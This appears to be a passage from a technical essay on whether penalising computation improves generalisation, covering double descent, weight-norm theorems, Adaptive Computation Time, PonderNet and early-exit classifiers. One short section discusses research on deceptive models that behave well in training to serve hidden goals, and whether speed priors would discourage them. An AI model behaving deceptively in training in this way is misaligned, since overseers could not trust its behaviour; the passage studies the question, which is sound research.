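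Curve fitting shows how this can happen. Suppose ten noisy measurements lie near a gentle curve. A polynomial with three coefficients can follow the trend but cannot pass through all the points. Only one polynomial with ten coefficients passes through every point, and it may swing wildly between them. With 100 coefficients, infinitely many polynomials pass through all ten points, and a method that favours small coefficients can select a smoother one. Past the threshold, test error depends on which of the perfect fits the training method selects.

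If a network's size is a good proxy for how slowly it runs, the fastest network that fits the training data is the smallest one, which is at the interpolation threshold, where test error is worst. Hubinger replies that this problem applies to penalties on total computation but not necessarily to penalties on depth. Research on how performance scales with size has found that networks with very different ratios of width to depth perform about equally well, so a penalty on depth need not be harmful.

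A commenter objects that double descent experiments vary layer width, and that networks of the same depth run at about the same speed. The objection is reasonable if speed means the number of sequential steps. But doubling the width of a fully connected layer quadruples both its weights and its operations, so the experiments cannot show which of the two causes the peak.

They also test a fixed cap on size rather than a penalty on computation. A wide network well past the threshold can fit its training data in many ways, and a penalty could favour those that take fewer steps without making the network narrower. Double descent gives little indication of how well that would work.

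Readers of Hubinger's *Inductive biases stick around* (2019) questioned how common double descent is. One, samsamoa, pointed out that it appears only when training continues far longer than necessary, and disappears with early stopping. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, accepted that it occurs in some situations but doubted that it does in the vast majority of realistic ones. The argument that speed priors select the worst possible size is much weaker for networks trained with early stopping.

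### Speed and deceptive models

Some AI safety researchers hope that a speed prior would make training less likely to produce deceptive models, which behave well in training because doing so serves some other goal. Such a model has to work out both how to do the task and why doing it serves its own goal, so a penalty on computation should favour a model that simply does the task. Hubinger objects that a model with memory could store its conclusion and look it up with little computation, and that an honest model might need a longer description, which could outweigh its advantage in speed. Hubinger also argues that a model might search for an algorithm while it runs. The fastest search tends to find algorithms that are easy to specify rather than ones that run fast, so the preference for speed may not carry over to the algorithm it finds. Hubinger doubts that a speed prior could solve the problem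 alone but thinks that some bias towards speed probably increases safety. These arguments are conceptual and have no direct bearing on whether limiting computation lowers test error.

### Whether speed priors apply to trained networks

Hubinger's 2019 post also uses double descent to explain why larger networks generalise better. If two networks both have zero training error, the larger one's lower test error cannot come from fitting the training data better, so training must have produced a better function. If training favours simple functions, that function is simpler than the smaller network's. Hubinger suspects that the complexity that matters is lower in the larger network, but does not expect the Kolmogorov complexity of its raw weights to be lower, because they contain a lot of noise.

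This argument can be extended to speed. A small network can run only algorithms that need little computation. A larger one can also run slower algorithms, so training can search more candidates for the simplest rule. On this view, larger networks generalise better because their size relaxes a speed constraint, which is the opposite of the strong form of the hypothesis. Double descent experiments cannot establish this because they do not separate operations from parameters.

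Other researchers reject the whole approach. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, criticise the claim that training will probably produce deceptive models because there are more of them than honest ones. In a later discussion, Belrose objected to drawing conclusions about neural networks from Solomonoff's theory or from circuit priors, because gradient descent, the standard training method, works very differently. It adjusts the weights of a circuit whose structure, size and running time are already fixed, rather than choosing between short and long programs or between fast and slow circuits.

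Belrose does think that training involves a kind of simplicity. Under weak assumptions, random initial weights already favour low-frequency functions, whose output changes gradually as the input changes. This preference comes from the network's design and initial weights, not from how long a function takes to compute. The essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* proposes that deep learning succeeds because it searches for simple algorithms that explain the data, which is closer to Hubinger's view.

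Simpler functions are still favoured when all programs have the same length. *From SLT to AIT* considers all programs of one fixed length and gives them equal probability. If that length is 1,000 bits, a function that needs only 200 bits leaves 800 that can take any value, so at least 2⁸⁰⁰ programs compute it. A function that needs 900 bits may have only about 2¹⁰⁰ programs, which makes it far less likely.

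The essay then caps the programs' running time and memory. The predictor's total error is at most that of any program within the caps, plus that program's description length. A tighter cap can weaken this guarantee by excluding a program that is both short and accurate. A similar result covers neural networks, with description length replaced by the share of weight settings that give nearly the same function. This result assumes Bayesian averaging over all the weights, which gradient descent does not do. The essay also expresses doubt that every kind of network favours the same functions as programs do.

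This answers the objection about fixed length, but not the one about fixed running time. Two 200-bit functions get the same probability even if one finishes in ten steps and the other only just meets the time limit. An ordinary network similarly has a fixed cap on computation but no penalty for using all of it, whereas most arguments about speed priors concern such a penalty.

### Weight penalties and the cost of computation

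An ordinary penalty on weights might discourage computation indirectly, even if nothing explicitly penalises computation time. Two recent theorems suggest that this effect depends on whether the network reuses its weights.

Jacot studies residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to its input and has its own weights. The theorem relates a penalty on these weights to the size of the smallest circuit that approximates the same function. Jacot considers functions for which the number of gates in this circuit grows no faster than ε^(−γ) as the allowed error ε shrinks. Halving the error multiplies this bound by 8 when γ = 3 and by 64 when γ = 6.

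When γ is greater than 2, the average of several functions with small circuits also has fairly small circuits. Training might therefore be able to approach a small circuit by gradual adjustment, whereas no known method for finding the smallest circuit is much better than brute force. Jacot also derives a generalisation bound. Ignoring logarithms, it implies that the squared test error of a function that fits the training data falls as N^(−2/(2+γ)) with N examples. Using 100 times as much data cuts the bound to about 16% when γ = 3, but only to 32% when γ = 6, so functions that need larger circuits for the same accuracy take more data to learn.

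The penalty in the theorem is roughly the sum of the absolute values of the weights, with each weight scaled by how much it affects the output. If this total is R, one can remove all but about R²/ε² connections while changing the output by at most ε. With R = 10 and ε = 0.1, about 10,000 connections remain, ignoring constants, however large the original network was. The remaining connections translate into a circuit of similar size. Conversely, Jacot shows how to turn small circuits into a residual network with a low penalty.

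The two directions do not match exactly, so translating a circuit into a network and back can square its size. Minimising the penalty could therefore yield a solution with a million gates when one with 1,000 exists. The result also applies only to sufficiently smooth functions, and one direction uses a measure of circuit size that favours shallow circuits. The theorem does not cover ordinary weight decay, which sums squared weights regardless of their effect on the output. Jacot has not proved that gradient descent finds the network with the lowest penalty.

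Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, considers a looped transformer whose weights also determine when it stops. Its memory grows with each pass, so it can run any program. Its weights have a fixed precision, meaning that each is a multiple of some small number δ. The theorem covers several penalties, including the sum of squared weights. For that sum, the smallest value that lets the network compute a function f is approximately

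δ² × K(f) / log₂ K(f)

and the approximation becomes exact, in relative terms, as K(f) grows without limit.

The proof translates networks into programs and back. A program can describe a network with n non-zero weights by listing their positions, which takes about log₂ n bits per weight, so a network with few non-zero weights has a short program. Conversely, a network can store a program in the pattern of which weights are non-zero, so each non-zero weight stores about log₂ n bits. A fixed set of additional weights then reads and runs the stored program. Each non-zero weight adds at least δ² to the sum of squares, and the construction uses the smallest weights it can.

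The formula does not include running time. The network can apply its block ten times or ten billion times with the same weights, so the penalty is the same. Musat's generalisation bound does not depend on the number of passes either. If a network fits all its training data and always stops, its error rate on new data is at most roughly its description length in bits divided by the number of examples. For a description of a million bits and 100 million examples, the bound is about 1%. Tian and Shen's bound on estimation error does rise with the number of passes, but it allows weights of unlimited precision. At fixed precision, a short description is enough for a guarantee, however long the program runs.

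The theorem describes a limit that practical networks may be far from reaching. For a program of about a million bits, the formula gives about 52,000 non-zero weights, but the construction in the proof needs about 387,000 just to store the program. The theorem also concerns the best possible weights and doesn't show that training finds them. Musat found that drawing the weights of very wide looped networks independently at random does not reproduce the simplicity prior in any straightforward way. Either networks with small weights almost never occur, or nearly all networks fail to produce any output.

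Together, the theorems suggest that a weight penalty discourages computation when additional operations need additional weights. Suppose a calculation repeats the same step 100 times, and the step uses 1,000 weights of 0.1 each. If each repetition has its own layer, the sum of squared weights is 1,000. A looped network stores the step once, so its sum is 10, plus a little for the weights that determine when to stop. Weight decay therefore pushes the layered network towards fewer repetitions but has almost no such effect on the looped one. Language models that write out intermediate reasoning also reuse their weights for every word they generate, which Musat treats as another form of looping. In networks that reuse weights in these ways, a preference for less computation has to come from a separate penalty on each step.

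## Adaptive Computation Time: charging a network for each step

A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, called the state, from each item to the next. An ordinary recurrent network applies its weights once per item. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2016) describes a method, ACT, that lets the network apply the same weights several times before moving on and penalises it during training for each application. The parameter count barely changes, so ACT varies the amount of computation and little else.

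### The stopping rule and the ponder cost

After each step, a small extra output called the halting unit produces a number between 0 and 1. The network adds up these halting values and stops at the first step where the total reaches a threshold, which Graves set at 0.99. Each step's halting value is also the weight on that step's output, except at the last step, where the weight is the remainder, 1 minus the total of the earlier halting values. For example, if the halting values are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the network stops at the third step and the weights are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2.

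| Step | Halting value | Running total | Weight on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The total passes 0.99 at step 3, so the network stops there with a remainder of 0.2. Its output is the weighted average of the outputs from all three steps. If those steps put the probability of "yes" at 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, the final answer is 0.54, although the latest estimate was 0.9. The network averages its states in the same way before it reads the next item.

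The ponder cost of an item is the number of steps plus the remainder, here 3 + 0.2 = 3.2. The training loss becomes

error + τ × (sum of the ponder costs of all items in the sequence)

where τ is the price of a step. At τ = 0.01, this item adds 0.032 to the loss.

The ponder cost includes the remainder because the number of steps changes only in jumps, and gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly. If the first halting value rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the network still takes three steps, but the remainder falls to 0.1 and the ponder cost to 3.1. When the first value reaches 0.49, the total reaches 0.99 at step 2, so the network stops one step earlier and the ponder cost drops from about 3.01 to 2.51. The gradient does not account for this jump, so training only lowers the remainder, by raising every halting value before the last.

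Graves also tried penalising the expected number of steps, treating each halting value as the chance of stopping at that point, but the networks learned to keep this proxy for computation low while still running for many steps. For example, if the first halting value is 0.98, the next eighteen are zero and the twentieth is 1, the expected number of steps is only 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 20 = 1.38, but the network runs for all twenty. The last output has a weight of just 0.02, so the networks made their late outputs large enough to dominate the weighted average.

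### Results on five tasks

Graves tested ACT on four artificial tasks and one real one, training 20 networks from different random starting weights at each price.

In the parity task, the network received a list of 64 numbers, each 1, −1 or 0, and had to determine whether the number of 1s was odd. Without ACT, the networks got almost 40% of the lists wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. With ACT and a τ of 0.03 or less, the average error was below 5%. In the logic task, each input specified up to ten logical operations, such as AND and XOR, to apply in turn. About 20% of sequences contained a mistake without ACT, and almost none did with ACT and a τ of 0.01 or less.

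In the addition task, the network kept a running total of up to five numbers with up to five digits each. ACT networks solved this perfectly at every penalty per step, and those that used the fewest steps took about one more for each extra digit, much as a person does in long addition. ACT helped less with sorting up to 15 numbers, where it cut the error from about 12% to 6%, and the best networks used roughly nine times as much computation as those without ACT. On the fifth task, predicting the next character of Wikipedia text, error was about the same with and without ACT, but the ACT networks took more steps at spaces and punctuation marks, where the next character is harder to predict.

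None of these experiments measured a generalisation gap. Graves generated new artificial examples throughout training, so the networks had no fixed set to memorise. The Wikipedia errors were measured on the training text, which was too large for the networks to overfit. ACT helped networks fit tasks they could not otherwise fit, whereas a regulariser usually improves generalisation while making the fit to the training data somewhat worse.

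### Extra steps, or the charge for them?

ACT lets a network take more steps but also penalises it for each one, so a comparison with an ordinary one-step network cannot separate the two effects. Varying the penalty is more informative. On the parity task, networks with smaller penalties learned faster and made fewer errors. On the logic task, a large enough penalty reduced the networks to a single step, and they then behaved exactly like networks without ACT. For these two tasks, the benefit evidently came from the extra steps.

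The penalty on each step may also have helped. On addition, networks with higher penalties needed fewer training examples. On parity, some networks with the lowest penalties took far more steps once the list had more than about 32 non-zero entries, which Graves reads as a sign of an inefficient algorithm. However, the lowest penalty was 0.0001, so Graves never tested ACT without one.

Nor do these experiments show whether the number of steps has to adapt to the input. Fojo, Campos and Giró-i-Nieto (2018), in *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested this with a network that repeats every item a fixed number of times, with no halting unit and no charge. They counted a task as solved at 98% accuracy. These are their results for addition:

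| Network | Average repetitions | Training steps to solve the task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | not solved |
| Fixed repetitions | 2 | not solved |
| Fixed repetitions | 3 | 997,000 |
| Fixed repetitions | 5 | 514,000 |
| Fixed repetitions | 8 | 576,000 |
| ACT, τ = 0.1 | 1.01 | not solved |
| ACT, τ = 0.01 | 5.08 | 899,000 |
| ACT, τ = 0.005 | 6.74 | 988,000 |
| ACT, τ = 0.001 | 11.91 | not solved |

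A network with five fixed repetitions solved the task in fewer training steps than any ACT network. On parity, a network with two fixed repetitions took 22,000 training steps, while the fastest ACT network took 53,000, although it averaged slightly fewer repetitions (1.81). Repetition explains the gains that Graves found on these tasks, and neither adapting the number of repetitions nor the penalty for each step was necessary.

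The last row of the table is the strongest evidence for the penalty on each step, since ACT failed with the smallest penalty and succeeded with two larger ones. But Fojo and colleagues also saw networks with too many fixed repetitions become unstable late in training, and they suspect that the error signal grew out of control as it passed back through so many steps. The penalty may have helped by keeping the computation short enough to train. That would help optimisation rather than generalisation, and the examples were again artificial, so the network didn't need to memorise them.

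### The charge as a prior

*Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time* (Figurnov, Sobolev and Vetrov, 2017) showed that a penalty per step is equivalent to a prior on the number of steps. The prior probability of a run of z steps is proportional to e^(−τz), up to some maximum number of steps. At τ = 0.1, each additional step multiplies the probability by about 0.90, and ten additional steps multiply it by 0.37. Because the logarithm of the prior falls by τ with every step, minimising the error plus τ per step amounts to finding the most probable number of steps, given the data and the prior.

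This is a narrow speed prior because it penalises the number of steps spent on an input but not the length of the program. Every step adds the same amount to the penalty, whereas Levin's measure adds one bit each time the number of steps doubles.

The method treats the halting values as real probabilities, which closes the loophole that Graves found. The network stops at a random step and outputs that step's result alone, so a late output counts only if the network is likely to reach it. Training uses a smooth approximation to this random choice. On CIFAR-10 images, with residual networks of 32 and 110 layers, the method gave about the same accuracy as ACT for the same number of operations.

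Figurnov and colleagues present this as a trade-off between speed and accuracy, and they do not suggest that the prior made the networks more accurate. Their experiment was not designed to find such an effect. They started from residual networks that had already finished ordinary training, so the penalty on computation was introduced late. Each layer also had its own weights, so an image that skipped layers was processed with fewer parameters as well as fewer operations.

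*PonderNet* (Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, 2021) uses a prior differently, but it also treats each halting value as the chance of stopping at that step if the network has not stopped already. With the values from the earlier example, the network stops at step 1 with probability 0.3, at step 2 with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and at step 3 with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.14. The remaining 0.21 goes to later steps. ACT measures the error of the averaged output, whereas PonderNet measures the error at every step and averages those errors, so a good answer at step 3 cannot make up for a bad one at step 1.

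The second part of PonderNet's loss pulls these stopping probabilities towards a geometric distribution, in which the chance of stopping is the same at every step. If that chance is 0.2, the average is five steps. The loss measures the mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If we ignore the maximum number of steps, the divergence is 1.6 for a network that always stops at step 1, 2.5 for one that always stops at step 5, and 3.6 for one that always stops at step 10. The penalty for always stopping at the same step therefore grows with the number of steps, and it is zero only if the network varies its stopping point as the geometric distribution does.

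The divergence equals a penalty per step, minus a reward for spreading the stopping point over many steps, plus a constant. With a prior average of five steps and the weight of 0.01 that Banino and colleagues put on the divergence, the penalty is about 0.002 per step, within the range that Graves tested. Banino and colleagues argue that simply minimising the number of steps is not necessarily a good objective. They suggest that practice at stopping in many different places may make each step more robust and so improve generalisation. This benefit would come from extra terms in the loss, as with the internal classifiers in the first section, and a network could have it without computing any less.

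PonderNet was much less sensitive to its settings than ACT. On parity, it failed only when the prior's average was about one step. With a prior average of ten steps, it settled on about three steps. ACT solved the task at only a few of the 20 per-step penalties that Banino and colleagues tried, one of which was zero, and its results varied widely between runs.

In some designs the penalty affects the main network only indirectly. *MEMO* (Banino, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2020) uses a separate network to decide when to stop, and penalises that network for the expected number of memory look-ups. No gradient passes between the two networks, so the penalty can affect the main weights only through the number of look-ups during training. On a task that requires combining two stored facts, one trained version used three look-ups and another used seven. The two versions retrieved the facts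 in different patterns but were equally accurate, so the shorter computation did not generalise any better. *Sparse Universal Transformer* (2023) also penalises the expected number of layers, but its stated purpose is to save computation.

### Problems longer than those in training

Penalising steps could help a network extrapolate if it leads the network to an efficient method that also works on harder inputs. Banino and colleagues tested PonderNet on the parity of lists of 96 numbers. Training lists had between 1 and 48 non-zero entries, and test lists had between 49 and 96. PonderNet's accuracy on the test lists was almost perfect, while ACT did no better than chance. PonderNet took about five steps on the test lists, nearly twice as many as on lists like those used in training.

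This is evidence for adapting computation to the input, as the weak form of the hypothesis proposes, because the network succeeded by computing more on harder problems. It is little evidence about the effect of penalising steps, because PonderNet and ACT both do that. They differ in how they combine outputs, how they measure error and whether they reward varied stopping points, and any of these differences could explain the result. The comparison also did not include a network with a fixed number of repetitions.

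In *The Neural Data Router*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) studied extrapolation in transformers that reuse one layer's weights at every step. In their main test, the network started with a symbol and applied a chain of functions to it, each defined by a table that the network had to learn. Training examples had one to five functions, and the longest test examples had nine or ten. The input listed the functions in the order they were applied (forward) or in reverse (backward).

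One transformer, which represents the distances between items, scored 23% on the long forward examples. Adding ACT raised this to 84% with the same number of training steps and to 99% with twice as many. On backward examples, it scored 13% with or without ACT. Greater depth may also explain part of the gain on forward examples, because ACT made it possible to train networks of up to 14 layers, while the plain transformer had 11. Csordás and colleagues also found training with ACT slow, unstable and very sensitive to the size of the penalty for each step.

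Their own design uses a copy gate, which lets each position in the input pass its value through a layer unchanged. In a chain of functions, the third function cannot be applied until the second has produced a result. The copy gate can keep the third function's position unchanged for several layers until that result is ready. ACT can end a position's computation early but cannot delay its start. With the copy gate and a form of attention that favours the nearest match, the network scored 100% in both directions. With the same attention but ACT in place of the gate, it scored 97% on forward examples and only 45% on backward ones, even after the longer training.

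Csordás and colleagues also varied the number of layers in their full design. Since the layers share weights, this changes the amount of computation without changing the parameter count.

| Layers | Forward, training lengths | Forward, longer | Backward, training lengths | Backward, longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| 10 | 100% | 75% | 100% | 62% |
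| 8 | 100% | 23% | 100% | 24% |
| 4 | 96% | 14% | 68% | 13% |

This comes close to the fair test described in the first section, and the result goes against the strong form. Networks with 8 and 14 layers did equally well on new examples of the usual length, but the 8-layer network failed on longer ones because it had too few layers to apply ten functions one at a time. This weakness did not show in the ordinary test scores, so an engineer who used them to choose the adequate network with the least computation would have chosen one that could not extrapolate.

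Abnar, Saremi and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptivity and Modularity for Efficient Generalization over Task Complexity*, separated the effects of adaptive depth and weight sharing. In their task, each number in a list of 100 can point to another position, and the network must follow the pointers until a stopping condition holds. They trained on about two million examples that required following one to four pointers and tested on examples that required five to nine. Adding ACT to a 32-layer transformer with separate weights in each layer reduced the number of layers it used but did not change its accuracy. Sharing the weights across layers considerably improved accuracy on longer chains, and adding ACT to the shared network improved it further.

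The transformer with separate weights tests the strong form more directly. Its computation fell and its stored parameters stayed the same apart from the small halting unit, yet it generalised no better. The further gain in the network with shared weights suggests that adaptive stopping helps mainly when every step performs the same operation, so that a longer problem needs only more repetitions.

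Abnar, Saremi and colleagues got their best results with Hyper-UT, which also assembles each layer's weights from a shared pool, in proportions that depend on the input. It followed longer chains more accurately than the plain shared network while using fewer layers. On ImageNet, it matched a standard 12-layer image transformer with an average of two layers and about a fifth of the operations. A simpler network with shared weights and ACT used seven layers and was less accurate than the standard one. The researchers attribute its lower accuracy to having too few parameters. Hyper-UT's pool supplies more without adding steps.

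### Test error with and without the charge

Work on the Universal Transformer, the looped design from the first section, explicitly claims that adaptive halting acts as a regulariser. In *Universal Transformers*, Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018) trained the model with and without ACT on fixed datasets, where overfitting is possible. On bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks, ACT lowered the average test error from 0.47% to 0.29% with 10,000 training examples per task, and from 8.5% to 7.8% with 1,000. ACT made translation results slightly worse.

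The largest difference was on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage several sentences long. Perplexity on held-out passages (lower is better) was 279 with six fixed steps and 134 with ACT. The adaptive network averaged about eight steps, so Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues also trained networks with eight and nine fixed steps. These did better than the six-step network but worse than the adaptive one. The researchers suggest that halting may regularise the network by encouraging fewer steps on some words while allowing more on others.

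This is good evidence for the weak form, because the adaptive network beat fixed networks that used similar amounts of computation. It doesn't support the strong form, because the adaptive network took more steps than the six-step network it far outperformed. The comparison also adds or removes halting and the penalty for each step together, so we would need another run, with halting but no penalty, to tell whether the penalty contributed anything.

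Sapunov (2026), in *Universal Transformers Need Memory*, includes such a run. The network is a single transformer block with 3.2 million parameters, which it can apply up to 18 times to a very hard Sudoku puzzle. Training used 3.8 million puzzles, and the test set had 423,000 others. These are the averages over three runs, with the standard deviation after each accuracy:

| Network | Average steps | Test puzzles solved |
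|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of steps | 18 | 53.4% ± 9.3 |
| ACT, no charge | 17.1 | 56.9% ± 0.7 |
| ACT, charge phased in | 11.4 | 57.0% ± 1.1 |

The penalty on each step removed about a third of the steps and left test accuracy unchanged. The halting mechanism made results more consistent even without the penalty. Sapunov attributes this to ACT averaging the outputs of all the steps, which smooths out the quirks of any one step. The best single run used a fixed 18 steps and reached 63.4%.

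When the same charge applied from the start of training, the one network tested stopped after about four steps and solved only 3.8% of the puzzles. Networks could also get stuck on short computations without any charge. If the halting unit's starting values made them stop after about two steps, as the usual settings do, most never learned to run for longer. A few steps are of little use on a hard Sudoku, so early in training the network gets no signal that many steps would solve it. To fix this, Sapunov started with halting values of about 0.05, so that the network begins with long computations and learns to shorten them.

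The experiments also show that the number of steps is a poor measure of computation when the size of a step can change. Sapunov gave the network extra memory slots, which it processes alongside the 81 cells of the puzzle. With the ponder cost applied, going from 8 slots to 64 cut the average number of steps from 11.6 to 8.25. But each step then had 145 items to process instead of 89, so the total number of items processed rose from 1,032 to 1,196 even though the ponder cost fell.

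With 3.8 million training puzzles, there may have been little overfitting for a charge to prevent. Sapunov also trained on only 1,000 puzzles, each in 1,000 altered versions, where a regulariser should help most. Without a charge, the network solved 100% of the training puzzles and 8.1% of the test puzzles. With the charge and ten times the weight decay, it solved 99.6% and 6.0%. Both settings changed together, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the charge, but the network still memorised nearly every training puzzle with the charge in place.

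## Shallow-Deep Networks: correct early answers that later layers overturn

Penalising each step of computation during training affects what a network learns. Stopping a trained network early doesn't change what it has learned, but it could still raise accuracy if the last layers turn right answers into wrong ones. *Shallow-Deep Networks* (Kaya, Hong and Dumitras, 2019) shows that this happens to many inputs in standard image classifiers. The paper says a network overthinks when it keeps computing after it could already have given the correct answer.

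### Internal classifiers and the confidence threshold

An ordinary image classifier makes one prediction, after its last layer. Kaya and colleagues attached six internal classifiers to each network, at the points where it had performed about 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of its operations. Each internal classifier shrinks its layer's output by pooling, which replaces each patch of numbers with a mixture of their average and their maximum. It then scores each label with a single weighted sum. Kaya and colleagues kept the classifiers this simple so that their accuracy would mostly reflect what the main network had computed by that point.

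Shallow-Deep Networks used four standard networks: VGG-16, ResNet-56, a Wide ResNet and MobileNet. The images came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same number of images, but 100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 training images each. The paper tested both separate training, which froze the weights of a finished network so that its final predictions did not change, and joint training from scratch.

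The network then stops at the first classifier whose confidence in its prediction reaches a set threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8, the first internal classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.55, and the second gives it 0.85. The network stops at the second and answers "cat" after about 30% of its operations. If none of the classifiers reaches the threshold, the network outputs whichever of its seven predictions had the highest probability, so it can run every layer and still return an early answer.

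### Wasteful and destructive overthinking

Kaya and colleagues looked most closely at VGG-16 with frozen weights on Tiny ImageNet, where it classifies 59% of test images correctly. For each image, they found the first classifier that gave the right answer. All figures below are shares of the whole test set.

| Share of operations performed | First correct answer here | First correct here, but wrong at the last layer |
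|---|---|---|
| 15% | 24% | 3% |
| 30% | 15% | 4% |
| 45% | 14% | 3% |
| 60% | 6% | 2% |
| 75% | 8% | 3% |
| 90% | 4% | 1% |
| 100% | 4% | none |
| Never correct | 25% | none |

For 71% of images, an internal classifier had the right answer before the last layer. For most of these, the last layer was also right, so the extra computation was wasted. For 16% of all images, an internal classifier was right but the last layer was wrong, which Kaya and colleagues call destructive overthinking. These images account for about two fifths of the network's errors, and in other networks the share was as high as half.

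An ideal exit rule, which would stop at the first correct answer, would classify 75% of the images correctly instead of 59%, with 43% fewer operations. Across the four networks, it would add 4 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, 13 on CIFAR-100 and 14 on Tiny ImageNet, and cut operations by 73%, 55% and 40% respectively.

Kaya and colleagues suggest that early layers respond to the overall shape of an object, while later layers also pick up details that can mislead. For 46 of the 10,000 test images, only the first internal classifier was correct. In one, the first classifier relied on the general shape of a banana, but the last layer focused on its exposed top and classified it as "ice cream". Such images illustrate how a late mistake can happen, but they make up less than half a percent of the test set.

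### The ideal rule and the real one

The ideal rule requires the correct label, so nobody can use it to decide when to stop on new images. It also exaggerates how much the later layers reduce accuracy, because it counts an image as correct if any of seven predictions is right. On a yes-or-no question, at least one of seven coin flips gives the right answer 99% of the time, but no rule for choosing among them could beat 50% without the label. Internal classifiers are much more accurate than coin flips, but some of their correct early answers are still luck.

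Later layers also correct far more mistakes than they introduce. The first internal classifier is right on 24% of images. By the last layer, the network has corrected mistakes on 38% of all images and introduced new ones on 3%.

The confidence threshold does not need the label. These are its results for VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, where the original network scores 58.6%:

| Limit on average operations | Accuracy, frozen weights | Accuracy, joint training |
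|---|---|---|
| 25% of the original | 34.4% | 36.8% |
| 50% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| 75% | 58.5% | 63.1% |
| No limit | 60.4% | 63.4% |

With frozen weights, the rule could save a quarter of the operations with almost no loss of accuracy. Its largest accuracy gain was 1.8 points, about a ninth of the gain possible with the ideal rule. On the easier CIFAR-10 images, accuracy rose only from 93.1% to 93.2%. Kaya and colleagues report improvements of up to 8%, but this appears to be the relative increase from 58.6% to 63.4%, which is 4.8 points and includes the effect of joint training.

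The real exit rule misses most of the overturned answers because the network had low confidence in them. These correct early predictions had an average confidence of about 0.3, compared with 0.6 for other correct predictions. A threshold low enough to accept them would also accept many wrong answers.

Disagreement between classifiers is a better sign of error than the network's confidence. Kaya and colleagues measured how much the final prediction differed from the six internal ones. Only 5.5% of misclassified images scored lower on this measure than the average correctly classified image, whereas the original network was more confident in 24% of its wrong answers than in its average correct one. A high score is a reason to distrust an answer, but it doesn't show which of the conflicting predictions is right.

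### Fewer reversals at about the same accuracy

Networks designed for early exits also replace correct early answers with wrong ones. Jazbec, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Anytime Classification in Early-Exit Architectures by Enforcing Conditional Monotonicity*, studied MSDNet, an image classifier built to give good predictions at several depths. On CIFAR-100, its average accuracy rose from each exit to the next. Yet for about 30% of test images, the network gave the correct answer at one exit and a wrong answer at a later one. For about a quarter of the images, the probability it assigned to the correct label fell by at least 0.5 at some point.

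Some of these answers changed more than once. For one image, the probability of the correct label was about 75% at the second exit, close to zero at the fourth, about 80% at the fifth and sixth, and close to zero again at the last. The 30% therefore includes images whose final answer was correct, so it does not measure how much accuracy an ideal exit rule could recover.

Jazbec and colleagues reduced the reversals by replacing negative scores with zero and then multiplying each class's scores from all the exits so far. A class that has scored well at several exits is then hard to overturn. Suppose the first exit scores cat, dog and car at 2, 3 and −1, and the second scores them at 3, 1 and 2. Without the extra weight that the method gives to later exits, the products are 6, 3 and 0, so cat gets a probability of two thirds. Car's product stays at zero at every later exit because its first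 score was negative.

This cut the share of images with reversals from about 30% to 13% without retraining. Accuracy stayed about the same in most tests and rose in some, including MSDNet on CIFAR-100. If most reversals were avoidable damage from the later layers, preventing more than half of them should have raised accuracy substantially. The method uses every exit the network has reached, so the improvement on CIFAR-100 came from combining predictions rather than computing less.

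### Separating the exit rule from the training

Early exits can improve accuracy for several reasons unrelated to saving computation. *Why should we add early exits to neural networks?* (Scardapane, Scarpiniti and colleagues, 2020) describes how the extra losses make deep networks easier to train and how the exits' predictions can be combined as an ensemble. It also describes a training penalty on the expected computation per input, similar to Graves's ponder cost, and lists the generalisation gap of each exit as an open question.

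Kaya and colleagues did not penalise computation in their training loss, but joint training added the losses of the internal classifiers. Those losses may have helped on their own, as the extra branch did for the Inception classifier. The internal classifiers also added parameters, so a comparison with the original networks does not hold the parameter count constant. On Tiny ImageNet, VGG-16 grew from 21.2 million to 26.8 million parameters and MobileNet from 3.4 million to 11.2 million.

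A fairer comparison is between the confidence rule and the best fixed exit in the same trained network. Kaya and colleagues' results for Tiny ImageNet make this possible:

| Network | Frozen weights, best fixed exit | Frozen weights, confidence rule | Joint training, best internal classifier | Joint training, confidence rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 59.3% | 60.4% | 63.1% | 63.4% |
| ResNet-56 | 53.9% | 54.0% | 54.1% | 55.1% |
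| Wide ResNet | 60.3% | 61.0% | 62.2% | 62.8% |
| MobileNet | 59.3% | 60.3% | 59.6% | 61.8% |

With frozen weights, the rule beat the best fixed exit by 0.1 to 1.1 points. With joint training, it beat the best internal classifier by 0.3 to 2.2 points, but the last layer may have been more accurate than that classifier, so the rule's advantage over the best fixed exit could be smaller. VGG-16 had the largest overall gain, and most of it came from joint training.

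For three of the four networks with frozen weights, the best fixed exit was the last layer. The exception was VGG-16, whose sixth internal classifier scored 59.3%, compared with 58.6% for its last layer. This is slight evidence for the strong form of the hypothesis, but the internal classifier has its own weights, and the 0.7-point difference is not much larger than the sampling error of either score.

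Even the confidence rule's small advantage is probably overstated. Kaya and colleagues used unlabelled images to find thresholds that met a given computation budget, but finding the most accurate threshold requires labels. If they compared thresholds on the test images, the best result partly reflects chance. Some of the gain may also come from images that passed through every layer, for which the network used its most confident prediction. A test could isolate the effect of stopping by running every layer on every image, combining the same seven predictions, and comparing the result with early exit at a threshold chosen on separate data.

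### Skipping layers at random during training

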